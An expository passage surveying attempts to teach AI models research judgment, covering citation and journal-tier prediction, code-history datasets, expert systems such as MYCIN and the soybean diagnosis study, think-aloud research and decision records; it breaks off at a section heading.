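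The same announcement describes a smaller chemistry test in which quick checking clearly helped. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw instrument files for one routine sample that a contract laboratory had already measured and analysed. One file was in a manufacturer's undocumented format. Claude worked out how to read it and confirmed this by reproducing the instrument's own totals for all 2,664 scans. It then calculated the sample's purity as 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. The format was relational tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, since the manufacturer could have explained it. Claude recovered it because the file contained a way to test each guess.

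Claude also suggested adding heavy water to the sample to identify four doubtful peaks, which the laboratory had independently done. Anthropic thinks this shows some scientific judgment. The check was sensible but standard for such peaks, so Claude could have learned it from a textbook.

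## Do reviews, citations and code histories record research judgment?

It can take years to find out whether a research choice was good, but researchers have already publicly judged a great deal of past work. They cite some papers and ignore others. Editors accept or reject manuscripts, reviewers give scores, and programmers save successive versions of their code. A model may be able to learn from these records what researchers value without anyone having to explain it, even though the records weren't made to teach research judgment.

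### Predicting which paper gets more citations

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* describes a two-stage attempt to learn from citations. The first stage trains a judge, a model that predicts which of two papers has more citations. The developers drew pairs from 2.1 million preprints, matching papers by subfield and approximate date because older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations regardless of merit. They kept only pairs whose citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the higher count, which left 720,341 pairs. The judge reads both titles and abstracts, writes out its reasoning, and picks a paper. Reinforcement learning rewards each correct answer.

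The developers tested the judge on 1,000 new pairs in which the winner had at least twice as many citations as the loser. They asked about each pair in both orders and counted the judge as correct only if it picked the winner both times. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model from 69.7% to 82.7%. On papers from 2025, published after the training data ended, it rose from 71.7% to 83.1%, so the judge was not simply relying on memorized citation counts. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6% on the first test. A large model evidently acquires most of this ability in normal training, and the citation data mainly helped a smaller one reach similar accuracy.

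The judge is not given the authors' names, but a paper's topic might indicate that it comes from a famous laboratory. To check whether this mattered, the developers used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer-science professor and came from the same subfield and quarter of the year, as well as 245 pairs on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so reputation and broad topic cannot explain the whole gain.

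A more basic difficulty is that an abstract usually reports how the work turned out. The judge may learn that methods that beat their competitors by a wide margin attract more citations, but a researcher choosing a project doesn't yet know how well a method will perform. Citations also measure what other people find useful to cite. In one example, the judge preferred a paper on a training algorithm to one on generating training data, partly because algorithms stay relevant for longer. That is a reasonable forecast of citations, but a researcher could agree with it and still have good reasons to work on the data.

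In the second stage, the developers used the judge to train another model to propose ideas. This model reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper and writes several follow-up ideas, and the judge compares each idea with all the others. If there are G ideas, the reward for one of them is

r = (number of comparisons it wins) / (G − 1).

This avoids scoring ideas on an absolute scale. Three frontier models then voted on whether the trained or the untrained model's idea had more potential, and the trained model won 81.5% of the time. When the developers repeated the training with a judge that had not learned from the citation data, the trained model still won 73.0% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from training the model to score well with a language model judge, and the citation data added 8.5 points. The voters were also language models, so they may have favored the same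 features of an abstract as the judge did. The developers did not carry out any of the ideas to see which ones worked.

### Predicting where a paper appeared

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* argues that journal placement records judgment better than citations do, because editors decide whether to publish a paper before anyone can cite it. The researchers sorted journals in eight social sciences into four prestige tiers. They used a language model to condense each article into a pitch of 120 to 150 words that left out the results, the journal and the authors. They then fine-tuned small models to predict the tier from the pitch. Leaving out the results makes this a better test of judging ideas than the citation comparisons.

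The researchers studied management in most depth. They trained models on 4,479 pitches and tested them on 120 new ones, 30 from each tier, so random guessing would score 25%. The best fine-tuned model, with only 4 billion parameters, scored 59.2%. They also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to rate the pitches. Individually, they were right 36.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right on 41.6% of the pitches where it produced a winner. Eleven frontier models averaged 31.1%. In the other seven fields, the best fine-tuned model scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology.

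The comparison with experts unfairly favors the fine-tuned model. The researchers asked the experts to rate each idea's quality, but trained the model to predict the tier of the journal that published it. An expert who rated an idea as weak was marked wrong if a top journal had published it. Each idea also had only about three expert ratings, and the experts agreed on the exact tier barely more often than chance.

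The frontier models worked from written criteria that defined the tiers by novelty and usefulness. The researchers also tried a shorter version and one that named journal rankings, but neither closed the gap. They conclude that a field's standards are tacit, so a model has to learn them from outcomes rather than instructions. Part of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is that the criteria give an exceptional idea strong novelty and a fair one modest novelty but don't define how much novelty counts as strong. Without examples, a model has to guess the boundaries, and many guessed badly. Six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches into a single tier.

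A model doesn't need to know the boundaries to say which of two pitches is better. The researchers ran that test as well, on 300 pairs:

| Model | Naming the tier (chance 25%) | Choosing the better of two (chance 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on management | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.0% | 78.7% |

GPT-5.2 scored 8% of the way from chance to perfect when naming an idea's tier, but 57% when comparing pairs of ideas. Even GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning chose correctly in 76.0% of the pairs. Frontier models could therefore rank the ideas fairly well, and much of what they lacked was knowledge of where these journals set the boundaries between tiers. The researchers deliberately put no examples in the prompts, so it is unknown how much of the gap a few dozen examples would have closed.

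Written reasoning didn't help either. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason before naming a tier, and it scored 40.3%, well below the models that had learned to output only the label. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse across the eight fields with extended reasoning than without it. The researchers take this as a sign that the judgment is hard to put into words. But the citation judge also reasons in writing, and it learned well by reinforcement, so the problem may be the four-tier task or this particular training method.

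### Quality, topic or prestige?

A model can predict a journal's tier without judging the idea if the topic reveals the journal. In the psychology list, the second tier includes the *Journal of Environmental Psychology*, the third includes the *Journal of Happiness Studies*, and the lowest includes the *Journal of Reproductive and Infant Psychology*. A model could learn to put any pitch about childbirth in the lowest tier, however good the idea. The fine-tuned models also did best in psychology. The best economics model correctly identified 80% of the articles in the lowest tier, which includes *Agricultural Economics* and the *Journal of Cultural Economics*. It identified only 46% of those in the top tier, whose five journals cover all of economics.

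The researchers reply that models scored near chance before fine-tuning, and argue that they should have done better if surface clues were enough, since their original training data probably included plenty about journal prestige. But the main prompts told the models to judge the contribution and named no particular journals, so the models had little reason to match topics to journals. Fine-tuning could have taught them which topics go with which tier. When the researchers named journal rankings in a prompt, frontier models started matching pitches to journals by topic and style, so the researchers left that prompt out of their main comparison. A fine-tuned model could also be matching by topic and style without saying so in its output.

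Two further tests leave the question open. When the researchers cut the management pitches to about 50 words, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, while a smaller model fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. The researchers see this as evidence that GPT-4.1 had learned more than surface features, but even a 50-word pitch reveals the topic. They also tried the management models on the other seven fields, and the average scores ranged from 32% to 38%. A general sense of what makes a good idea should have transferred better, unless the fields value different things. A more decisive test would compare pitches on the same topic from journals in different tiers, much as the citation study did with its topic-matched pairs.

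A model that learns exactly what editors value will also learn their prejudices. The researchers acknowledge that it may inherit a bias towards incremental work and dominant theories.

Some developers treat prestige as part of taste by definition. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)*, test whether models can reproduce an "Academic Taste Index" for papers in six disciplines. Citations make up 29.5% of the index, the journal's standing 15.3%, and the size and international spread of the team 10.1%. Gao and colleagues set the weights by measuring how well each component predicted citations and journal standing in a set of quantum-physics papers, so novelty counts only to the extent that it predicted those two things. One physics paper from 1998 scored 79 out of 100 for breaking with earlier work, 14 for teamwork and 46 overall. The same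 research could have scored almost nine points higher overall with a large international team.

Prestige is somewhat related to quality, and a model that predicts what a field rewards could help a researcher anticipate how colleagues will receive a project. But it would be a poor guide to neglected problems, because papers on them tend to have few citations and appear in minor journals.

### What peer reviews could add

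Peer reviews have two advantages over citations and journal placement. At conferences that publish them, they cover rejected papers as well as accepted ones, and they include reasons. Those reasons can be judgments about experiments, for example that a comparison is unfair or that an experiment cannot distinguish between two explanations.

There is little evidence so far on how much these reasons would teach a model about choosing research. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* mentions earlier projects that fine-tuned models on reviewers' feedback, but its own experiment uses reviews only as a test. The developers used the citation judge to predict which paper had the higher review score in each of 611 pairs submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Training on citations had raised its accuracy from 76.8% to 88.5%. Review scores and citations evidently have a lot in common, so the scores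 alone may add little to what a model can learn from citations. The written comments might add more. To find out, someone could train one model on papers with their scores and another on the same papers with comments as well, then test both on choosing between experiments.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. The journal-placement study cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies in which average agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. As with a mentor's answers, a model can average out random errors but not biases that most reviewers share. Reviewers usually see a finished paper, so their advice comes after the researcher has made most of the choices.

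### Reading decisions from code

Code histories are closer to the choices researchers make. Many machine-learning researchers keep their code in Git, a program that stores each saved change, called a commit, with its date. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, built a dataset called ResearchTrails from these histories. They started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and found matching code for about 5,000. They kept only projects with at least five commits before the paper came out, spread over at least 30 days. More than half of the 5,000 had too few commits, probably because many researchers upload their code only when it is finished. The final dataset contains 13,271 decisions from 599 projects, about 4% of the original papers.

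GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the research decisions by reading each project's commits in order and classifying whether each one began, supported or changed a decision. One decision could span many commits, and 57% of the commits, such as routine software updates, were unrelated to any decision. The model had to quote lines from the code to support each decision, and a program discarded any quotation that did not match the record exactly. Gong and colleagues also instructed the model never to invent a motive, so the dataset shows what researchers changed but seldom why.

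One of the projects studied how to adjust a trained network by changing the shape of its activation functions, the simple functions applied between its layers. The researchers introduced a new function on 6 September 2024, replaced it four days later, and replaced it again in November. They also tried training on noisy data but abandoned the idea. Across the whole dataset, researchers later replaced 12.1% of their decisions and abandoned 11.5%.

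To test whether the histories teach anything, Gong and colleagues gave a small Google model the first one, two or three decisions of 134 other projects and asked it to predict the next. A second model scored each prediction from 0 to 2 for acting on the right part of the project and from 0 to 2 for making the right kind of change. It ignored details such as exact settings. In some versions of the test, the predictor also had examples from a training set of 19 projects, or written guidance that Claude Opus 5 had distilled from them:

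| Help given to the predictor | Average score out of 4 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| Guidance from the final papers | 1.33 |
| Guidance from the decisions in random order | 1.35 |
| The two most relevant projects as examples | 1.44 |
| Guidance from the decisions in their real order | 1.62 |

Code histories therefore contain information about how a project developed that the final papers lack, and nearly all of the benefit depended on the order of the decisions. The ordered guidance also scored highest with a different scoring model. But 1.62 is still a low score. As a check, Gong and colleagues had a model write near misses, which were in the same general area as the real decision but concerned a different part of the project, and these averaged 2.39.

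The guidance shows what the predictor learned. If a project has data but no way of measuring results, the next step is probably to define a metric. If a new method has one prominent setting, the researchers will probably vary it. When nothing else applies, the best guess is another change to whatever they worked on last. These rules describe how projects usually unfold, which is useful for a beginner to know. But the guidance also lists things that nobody can infer at such an early stage, including whether the next decision will last. Predicting this is much closer to research taste than knowing which decisions are typical.

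The scoring has the same limitation, because it rewards similarity to what the researchers did. They later undid almost a quarter of their decisions, so a model can get full marks for predicting a mistake and lose marks for suggesting something better. Gong and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the next decision. Fine-tuning raised its score from 1.03 to 1.20, and reinforcement learning with the score as the reward then raised it to 1.51. The model became better at imitating researchers, which would improve its judgment only to the extent that they chose well. The dataset could support a harder test, in which a model predicts whether the researchers will keep a given decision.

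Two example conversations hint that the histories can teach more than the usual order of work. In both, GPT-5.6 Sol first suggested trying a remedy for a problem. With guidance from the trajectories, it instead suggested a small experiment to find which component was at fault. Most experienced researchers would probably prefer the second answer, but two chosen examples are weak evidence.

### Choices that leave no public trace

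A code history includes an idea only if someone wrote code for it. Researchers reject many ideas in conversation or after a rough calculation, and those rejections are a large part of good judgment. Citations and journal tiers also leave out the projects that people decided against, since they can be used to compare only published papers.

All 599 projects in ResearchTrails ended in a paper at a competitive conference. A model can learn from these projects how researchers drop one component and carry on, but not how they recognise that a whole project should stop. The code histories of failed projects usually stay on private servers.

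Even the public histories lack much of the evidence researchers were responding to. To keep the data manageable, Gong and colleagues removed the outputs from notebooks, which mix code with its results, and included only the names and sizes of log files. Future versions could restore some of these results. Without them, a model can learn that a researcher replaced a function after four days, but not which scores persuaded her to.

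## Can experts write their judgment down?

The simplest way to find out why a researcher replaced a function is to ask her. AI developers tried asking experts on a large scale in the 1970s and 1980s, when they built expert systems. These programs gave advice by applying rules taken mostly from interviews with experts.

MYCIN, which a Stanford team developed in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections. One of its rules was roughly that if the patient has a primary bloodstream infection, the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, and the bacteria probably entered through the gut, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that they are *Bacteroides*. The 0.7 was an expert's estimate of how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. If two rules supported the same conclusion with strengths a and b, MYCIN combined them as a + b − ab, so another rule with a strength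 of 0.4 would have raised 0.7 to 0.82.

The people who got such rules out of experts called themselves knowledge engineers. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who helped found the field, described their work as an art in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977). An engineer would interview a specialist, draft some rules, run the program on past cases and show the specialist where it had gone wrong. The specialist would suggest a missing condition or an exception, and they would try again. Even for a narrow field, this usually took months or years. Feigenbaum called knowledge acquisition the bottleneck, because the part of the program that applied the rules was fairly simple. A system's performance depended mainly on how much specialised knowledge the engineers could put into it.

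Experts can put some of their judgment into rules, at least for a narrow task with a known list of possible answers. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists who did not know which recommendations came from MYCIN rated 65% of its treatments acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% of those chosen by each of five Stanford faculty members.

### Do experts follow rules?

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an applied mathematician, thought that knowledge engineers were looking for rules that experts no longer had. Their *From Socrates to Expert Systems* compares the engineers to Socrates, who asked the prophet Euthyphro for a rule that distinguishes pious acts from impious ones and got only examples. Feigenbaum had the same trouble. When he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would agree, then add that anyone who had seen enough cases would know the rule wasn't true. Feigenbaum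 complained that at that point knowledge threatens to become "ten thousand special cases".

Feigenbaum thought that experts still used rules but had stopped noticing them, much as adults tie their shoes without thinking about the steps. The Dreyfus brothers thought that learners start with rules and move to cases. A beginner at chess learns to exchange pieces whenever she captures more value than she loses. With experience she recognises things that nobody has defined exactly, such as a weakened king's side, and later she chooses a plan and uses it to decide which features of the position to ignore. Through successes and failures, she gradually replaces her rules with a large stock of situations and the responses that suit them. If they were right, an interviewer who asks an expert for rules will get the ones she learned as a beginner, or ones she has made up to be helpful.

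It is hard to tell from interviews who is right, because an expert who has forgotten her rules will give the same answers as one who has none. The brothers concluded in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* that rules taken from experts could not even produce systems as good as those experts. MYCIN's evaluation is evidence against that as a general claim. But whichever view is right, the knowledge engineer cannot write down a rule that the expert cannot tell him.

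Dreyfus and Rousse (2018), replying to criticism from the psychologist Fernand Gobet, point out that the brothers' account always included experts who are unsure what to do and stop to deliberate rather than act on intuition alone. Research decisions are often like this. A driver entering a bend has a second to react, but the researcher with two poor runs can think for days, argue with colleagues and do calculations on paper. She can probably explain more of her choice than the driver can, though still not what made the curve look wrong to her.

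Engineers also failed to collect some of what experts could have told them. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe did extended fieldwork among people who built expert systems, and noticed that when they described their own jobs, they counted writing code and solving problems as work, but not meetings or backing up files. She connected this habit with their selective way of gathering knowledge from experts, and with their systems' tendency to "fall off the knowledge cliff", the builders' phrase for failing suddenly on cases slightly outside the rules. Forsythe thought these failures came partly from the builders' unspoken assumptions about what counts as knowledge, though the builders considered the problem purely technical.

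Engineers also lost some of what experts knew because of the languages they wrote their rules in. Roy argues in *Knowledge versus Knowledge Representation*, an essay for an MIT course, that any formal representation commits its users to particular categories and ways of reasoning, which biases what they record. An expert who said "usually, unless the patient looks really ill" had to turn this into conditions and a number.

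### Soybean diseases

A program can also learn from an expert's decisions without asking for her reasons. Ryszard Michalski and Richard Chilausky compared the two approaches in 1980, using soybean diseases. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes the resulting system, which covered 17 diseases and had two sets of rules.

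For one set, plant pathologists described how they make diagnoses and the team turned the descriptions into rules. Each rule divided the symptoms into significant ones and merely confirmatory ones. The program then calculated how well a plant matched the rule as

match = 0.8 × S + 0.2 × C,

where S is the average match on the significant symptoms and C the average on the confirmatory ones. For example, the significant signs of powdery mildew are that it appears in August or September, that the leaves are abnormal and that mildew grows on their upper surface. The confirmatory signs are low rainfall and at least normal temperatures. A plant with all the significant signs and one of the two confirmatory ones scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

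For the other set, the team gave a learning program descriptions of a few hundred plants that pathologists had already diagnosed, and the program produced rules that fitted the diagnoses. Michalski and colleagues tried both sets of rules on 340 cases. If several diseases matched almost equally well, the system listed them all, with the best match first.

| Result on 340 cases | Rules from the pathologists' descriptions | Rules learned from diagnosed plants |
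|---|---|---|
| Best match was correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease was somewhere on the list | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases listed | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The program therefore learned more from the pathologists' decisions than from their explanations. But their explanations were better than the famous comparison of 97.6% with 71.8% suggests. Their rules almost always put the correct disease on a list of about three, and mostly went wrong in ranking it. The ranking depended partly on the weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which the team had assumed for every disease rather than obtained from the pathologists. The experts could say which symptoms mattered, but the rules poorly captured how much each one mattered.

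Some of the gap may also be due to mistakes. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports an analysis by Marion Edwards, who had tried to repeat the study with a public version of the data. The pathologists' rule for one root disease required below-normal rainfall, but all ten public cases had above-normal rainfall. For a leaf disease, the two sets of rules contradicted each other about rainfall, and Edwards could not tell whether the pathologists' rule or the data was wrong. She also could not reproduce the published results for the pathologists' rules, but her data differed from the original, so this does not show that the results were false.

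The learning program also depended on expert knowledge. The team, half of whom were plant pathologists, first had to choose 41 features to record for each plant, such as whether leaf spots had yellow halos. If they had recorded only the colour of the stem, the program would have learned very little from any number of diagnosed plants.

### Explaining and thinking aloud

Experts' explanations can be wrong as well as incomplete. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the higher mental processes behind their choices. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the rightmost pair far more often than the leftmost. None of the shoppers mentioned position when they explained their choices.

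Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain a choice by unknowingly inferring what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by observing its actual cause. These explanations are often right. They think the explanations are accurate when the real influence was both noticeable and a plausible cause, and inaccurate otherwise. A researcher who dropped a method because its error doubled will probably say so, but if she dropped it because she read the results late on a Friday, she will probably give some other reason and believe it.

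If an expert's explanation is a guess about what would plausibly cause such a choice, an outsider could have made the same guess, and a language model trained on millions of explanations could have generated it too. Experts' reasons therefore add something new to a model's training data only where they differ from what the model would have generated without them.

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a different kind of report, in which people say aloud whatever passes through their minds during a task, without explaining or justifying it. They argued that this gives a fairly accurate record of what people attend to, since the words only express what is already in mind, and that it slows people down without changing how they think. Asking people to explain themselves does change how they think, because they must look for connections they would not otherwise have considered.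 Reports made after a task are less reliable, and psychologists have found a good deal of forgetting and invention in them.

Both pairs of psychologists can be right, though they often appear as opponents, as in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*. People may know what they are thinking about without knowing why it came to mind. A researcher thinking aloud over a loss curve might say, "Big spike there. Could be bad data. What was in that batch?" A model could learn from this what she looks at and the order in which she considers possible causes, but not how she recognised that this spike was worth worrying about.

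Ericsson and Simon also explain how to study experts by recording them as they think aloud. Psychologists choose tasks typical of the experts' everyday work, check that the experts perform as well as usual on them in a laboratory, and then record them. They have reproduced skilled performance in the laboratory for many activities, including typing and understanding text. For research, someone could take a real decision from a finished project, show an experienced researcher the results available at the time, and record her while she decides. An hour of recording would capture how she reads a table of results, but it would miss ideas that come to her days later, and it is too short for a decision about whether to spend two years on a problem.

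### Paying for reasons

AI companies already pay specialists to write and grade training material, often through recruiting firms. One of these firms, Mercor, said in October 2025 that its experts earned more than $85 an hour on average. That average covers many professions, and leading AI researchers would charge much more, but large AI companies could still afford their explanations. If a researcher takes 20 minutes to explain a decision, 10,000 explanations would cost about $280,000 at $85 an hour and $3.3 million at $1,000 an hour, far less than these companies spend on computing. As with mentors' answers, the records behind the decisions are probably harder to get than the explanations.

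A mathematics study published by OpenAI in 2023 gives some idea of how much detailed human judgment can add. People marked about 800,000 individual steps in solutions written by a language model as right, wrong or unclear. The researchers trained a second model on these marks and used it to choose the best of many attempted solutions to each problem. It chose a correct one for 78% of the test problems, against 72% for a model that had learned only from whether final answers were correct. But the markers did not have to explain their marks, and a step in a proof is already right or wrong when it is written, whereas approval of a step in a research project is only an opinion, like a mentor's verdict.

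People do learn something from each other's reasons, since raters can agree more after discussing a case. But written criteria did little to help frontier models sort ideas into journal tiers. To measure what researchers' reasons add, developers could train one model on the researchers' decisions alone, a second on the same decisions with the researchers' reasons, and a third on those decisions with reasons invented by a language model. If the second model did no better than the third, the researchers' reasons would have been no more useful for training than plausible guesses.

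A reason written long after a decision has problems beyond those Nisbett and Wilson found. Suppose a researcher drops her method because the results are slightly disappointing, a colleague sounds bored by them, and her computing time runs out the next day. Six months later, a company pays her to explain the decision. By then she has heard that another laboratory also failed with the method, and she has forgotten about the computing time. She writes that the effect was too small to justify further work. This is a good reason, and a grader would probably mark it higher than the true account. A model trained on it will learn how researchers defend their decisions, which it could already learn from papers.

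### Records kept during the work

Researchers could avoid the problem of hindsight by writing down their reasons before they know how things turn out. In *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (*PLOS Biology*), Trattner (2026) proposes something similar for work that involves AI. AI systems now help decide what to study, but journals ask researchers to disclose only that they used AI, not which choices it influenced. Trattner recommends keeping a short record during the work so that others can check those choices.

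Papers currently rarely contain this information. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* reports on a review of 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which methods it suggested or which of its suggestions the researchers accepted, revised or rejected.

*Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) recommends a similar record, in which the AI system notes its important claims and inferences as it works, so that the record shows the path it took and not a plausible derivation put together at the end. The record would also include why people revised, qualified or abandoned a result. It is meant to let a person verify the work, and would not reveal every internal computation of the model.

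*TRACE* (2026) describes software that does much of the recording. A researcher directs an AI agent, and the software keeps her requests and comments in her own words. The agent notes what it proposed, what it chose and why, what it changed, and how it checked the result. Git saves these notes with the files they concern. Trial analyses go in one folder and the manuscript in another, so moving an analysis into the manuscript is a decision that the team records. These records address the main weakness of the code histories in ResearchTrails, which show changes but seldom the reasons for them.

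These proposals aim to make research accountable rather than useful for training. A researcher who knows that reviewers may read her record will be careful about what she writes, and is unlikely to say that she chose a dataset because she was tired of the old one. The reason that a person or an AI agent gives for a choice may also differ from what caused it. Writing the reason down promptly prevents forgetting and keeps the outcome from influencing it, but does not give anyone better access to the causes of their own decisions.

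Even so, a reason recorded at the time has an advantage over a remembered one, because others can compare it with what happened next. If a researcher writes "I think this is a tuning problem, 70% likely" before she changes the learning rate, the next run gives some evidence about whether she was right. Over a few hundred entries, a developer could find out whose reasons predict results and give those reasons more weight in training. It would not matter much whether the reasons had actually caused the decisions, as long as they were good ones.

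### Trajectories rebuilt from finished work

Records of this kind will take years to accumulate, whereas millions of finished papers already exist. In *IdeaTrail*, Guo (2026) tries to work backwards from those papers. The dataset contains 1,170 research trajectories, all written by language models, each leading from a broad question to a research idea or a full proposal.

Guo recognises that many paths could lead to the same proposal, and that a model given the ending will tend to write a path that leads straight to it. The system therefore divides the work between two models. The Advisor is given the finished proposal and decides which parts must not appear before a given stage. The Generator is given only the opening question and the work so far. It searches the literature, reads papers, checks claims, compares candidate ideas and writes notes, using only sources available before a set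 date. The Advisor sends back any step that gives away the ending, invents evidence or searches for the full title of a paper that no earlier search had found.

This is a careful way to keep hindsight out of the text, but hindsight still determines which trajectories are included. If the Generator's idea moves outside the intended problem or mechanism, the trajectory counts as a failure and is repaired or rejected. Smaller differences are allowed, and because of them 482 trajectories stop at an idea, while the other 688 continue to a proposal. The Generator can therefore explore other ideas along the way, but it has to end near one that somebody has already had. As a result, the dataset, like ResearchTrails, contains rejected ideas but hardly any abandoned questions. Guo acknowledges that the trajectories may be more coherent than real research and contain too little unsuccessful exploration.

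The reconstruction also cannot recover what the paper's authors privately thought. A trajectory draws only on the finished work, other public text and the models that generated it, so by the data-processing inequality it contains no more information about the authors' private reasons than those sources do. Some trajectories use a portrait of the first author's interests and habits to make the choices more realistic, but Guo's system derives that portrait from the author's earlier papers.

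A model might still learn useful habits from such trajectories, such as checking a claim against its source before building on it. Students learn from a textbook's worked examples in the same way, even though nobody solved the problems exactly as shown. About 88% of the actions in IdeaTrail involve searching for or reading material. The trajectories end before any experiment begins, so a model could not learn from them what to do after two poor runs. Guo acknowledges not having shown that training on them improves research agents.

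Reconstructed decisions can also be used to test AI systems. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) checks whether these systems make the same choices as a paper's human authors. Its questions about writing, for example, pair the authors' choice with a plausible alternative, such as presenting a result as the main finding or as a supporting check. The question writer has to take the authors' choice from the paper alone. The authors may never have considered the alternative, and, as with ResearchTrails, a system can earn credit for copying a mistake.

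### Ten thousand special cases

Expert systems failed partly for reasons that no longer apply. Knowledge engineers had to turn everything into formal rules, so an expert who kept producing exceptions was a serious problem. A language model can read the exceptions in ordinary prose and learn from examples without anyone stating a rule. Ten thousand special cases would have overwhelmed Feigenbaum's engineers, but that is a fairly ordinary size for a fine-tuning dataset, and ResearchTrails is already larger.

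The Dreyfus brothers knew of this alternative. In an essay on the history of AI, they contrast researchers who built programs out of symbols and logic with a rival school that simulated networks of neurons and took learning as its model of intelligence. Their account of expertise is much closer to how developers train a neural network than to how researchers built MYCIN, so their objection to rules does not apply to a model that learns from cases.

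Forsythe's criticism is less dated. A company that commissions explanations from researchers also has to decide what to ask for. If the form has boxes for just the hypothesis and the supporting evidence, researchers will leave out that the only person who understands the old code is about to resign, which may have been the best reason for the decision.

The soybean study suggests a more modest use for experts' explanations. The pathologists were good at saying what to look at, and the learning program was better at working out how much each symptom should count. Developers could likewise ask researchers what they check before dropping a method, make sure the training data includes that information, and let the model learn how to weigh it from decisions.

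But soybeans were an easy case for learning from examples. The same 17 diseases came back every year, and the pathologists' diagnoses were reliable enough to serve as the right answers. Research decisions rarely repeat so closely, and researchers are often wrong. A model that learns from their decisions also needs data on how the decisions turned out, which an expert interviewed at the time cannot provide.

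## Could AI companies' internal research records fill the gap?

An expert who explains a decision as she makes it cannot know how it will turn out, but her employer's records may eventually show the outcome. Suppose the researcher with two poor runs works at a large AI company. The company's servers hold both runs, their settings and code, and any later runs by colleagues who tried the method again. They may also hold the message telling her team she was giving up on the method.

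### What a company has on file

Companies have revealed some of the records they keep by writing about their own use of AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses counts of experiments going back to January 2025, researchers' sessions with coding agents, and the number of daily posts in a channel where researchers ask for technical help. Much of Anthropic's daily work happens in Slack, a workplace chat program, according to its *Introducing Claude Tag*. The company's agents can also search code, documents and meeting notes, according to its *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026).

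| Record | What it could supply | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Run settings and results | Failed runs that never reached a paper | Why anyone started or stopped them |
| Code changes | Versions that researchers tried and dropped | Ideas rejected before anyone wrote code |
| Planning documents | Choices between projects, with the official reasons | Doubts that the writer kept from managers |
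| Chat and meeting notes | Some of what people would otherwise only say aloud | Private messages and talk in corridors |
| Sessions with AI agents | Instructions, corrections and changes of direction, in order | Whatever the researcher thought but did not type |

All of these would help with knowledge that somebody has written down but kept private. Only chat, meeting notes and agent sessions help much with knowledge that people share by talking, and they capture only part of it. Anthropic tells its teams that "if it's not written down and accessible, it doesn't exist" for an agent.

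Written exchanges with agents are replacing some conversations between researchers. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours where researchers could get help with their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at such troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding them. An agent session records the researcher's question, which a conversation would not. But the agent answers it instead of an experienced colleague, so the session doesn't capture what that colleague knows.

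A model might learn some of what researchers have never managed to put into words, even though no record can state it directly, because the archive links thousands of training curves to what researchers did after seeing them. Unlike Polanyi's medical students, the model would have no teacher to correct it, so it would have to judge from later runs which reactions to a curve were right.

Companies' internal records probably contain the least about how people choose what to work on. When OpenAI classified the text that its agents produced for researchers, only a minimal share was high-level planning. That share understates how much planning the sessions contain, because a decision takes far fewer words than the code that implements it. But people still set the company's research priorities, and they may do so mostly in meetings.

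### A precedent from chemistry

The study of failed chemical syntheses mentioned earlier is good evidence that a private archive can improve decisions. At Haverford College, Raccuglia, Elbert and colleagues trained a program to predict whether a set of ingredients and conditions would produce a crystalline material (*Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments*, 2016). The data covered nearly 4,000 experiments, according to Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016), and the team had to transcribe the failed ones from unpublished notes. Fierce Biotech's *Machine learning tool mines lab notebooks for lessons from failed reactions* quotes the team as saying that they also added descriptions of chemical properties to the raw notebook entries.

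The team then tried the program on new amines, a class of nitrogen compounds. ChemistryViews reports that the reactions it recommended succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists, so its failure rate was half theirs. It did equally well whether or not the amines resembled those it had encountered before, so it had not just memorised recipes.

A program that predicts success or failure needs examples of both, so published successes alone could not have trained this one. But the failures may not explain its whole lead over experienced chemists, who have seen many reactions fail too. The program could also compare thousands of experiments at once.

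Its task was much narrower than most research decisions. People had already chosen what kind of material to make, the chemists could soon see whether a reaction had worked, and the archive contained thousands of similar attempts. An AI company's experiments are more varied, and their outcomes are less clear. But its software records most experiments automatically, so nobody has to type up old notebooks.

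### Replaying researchers' detours

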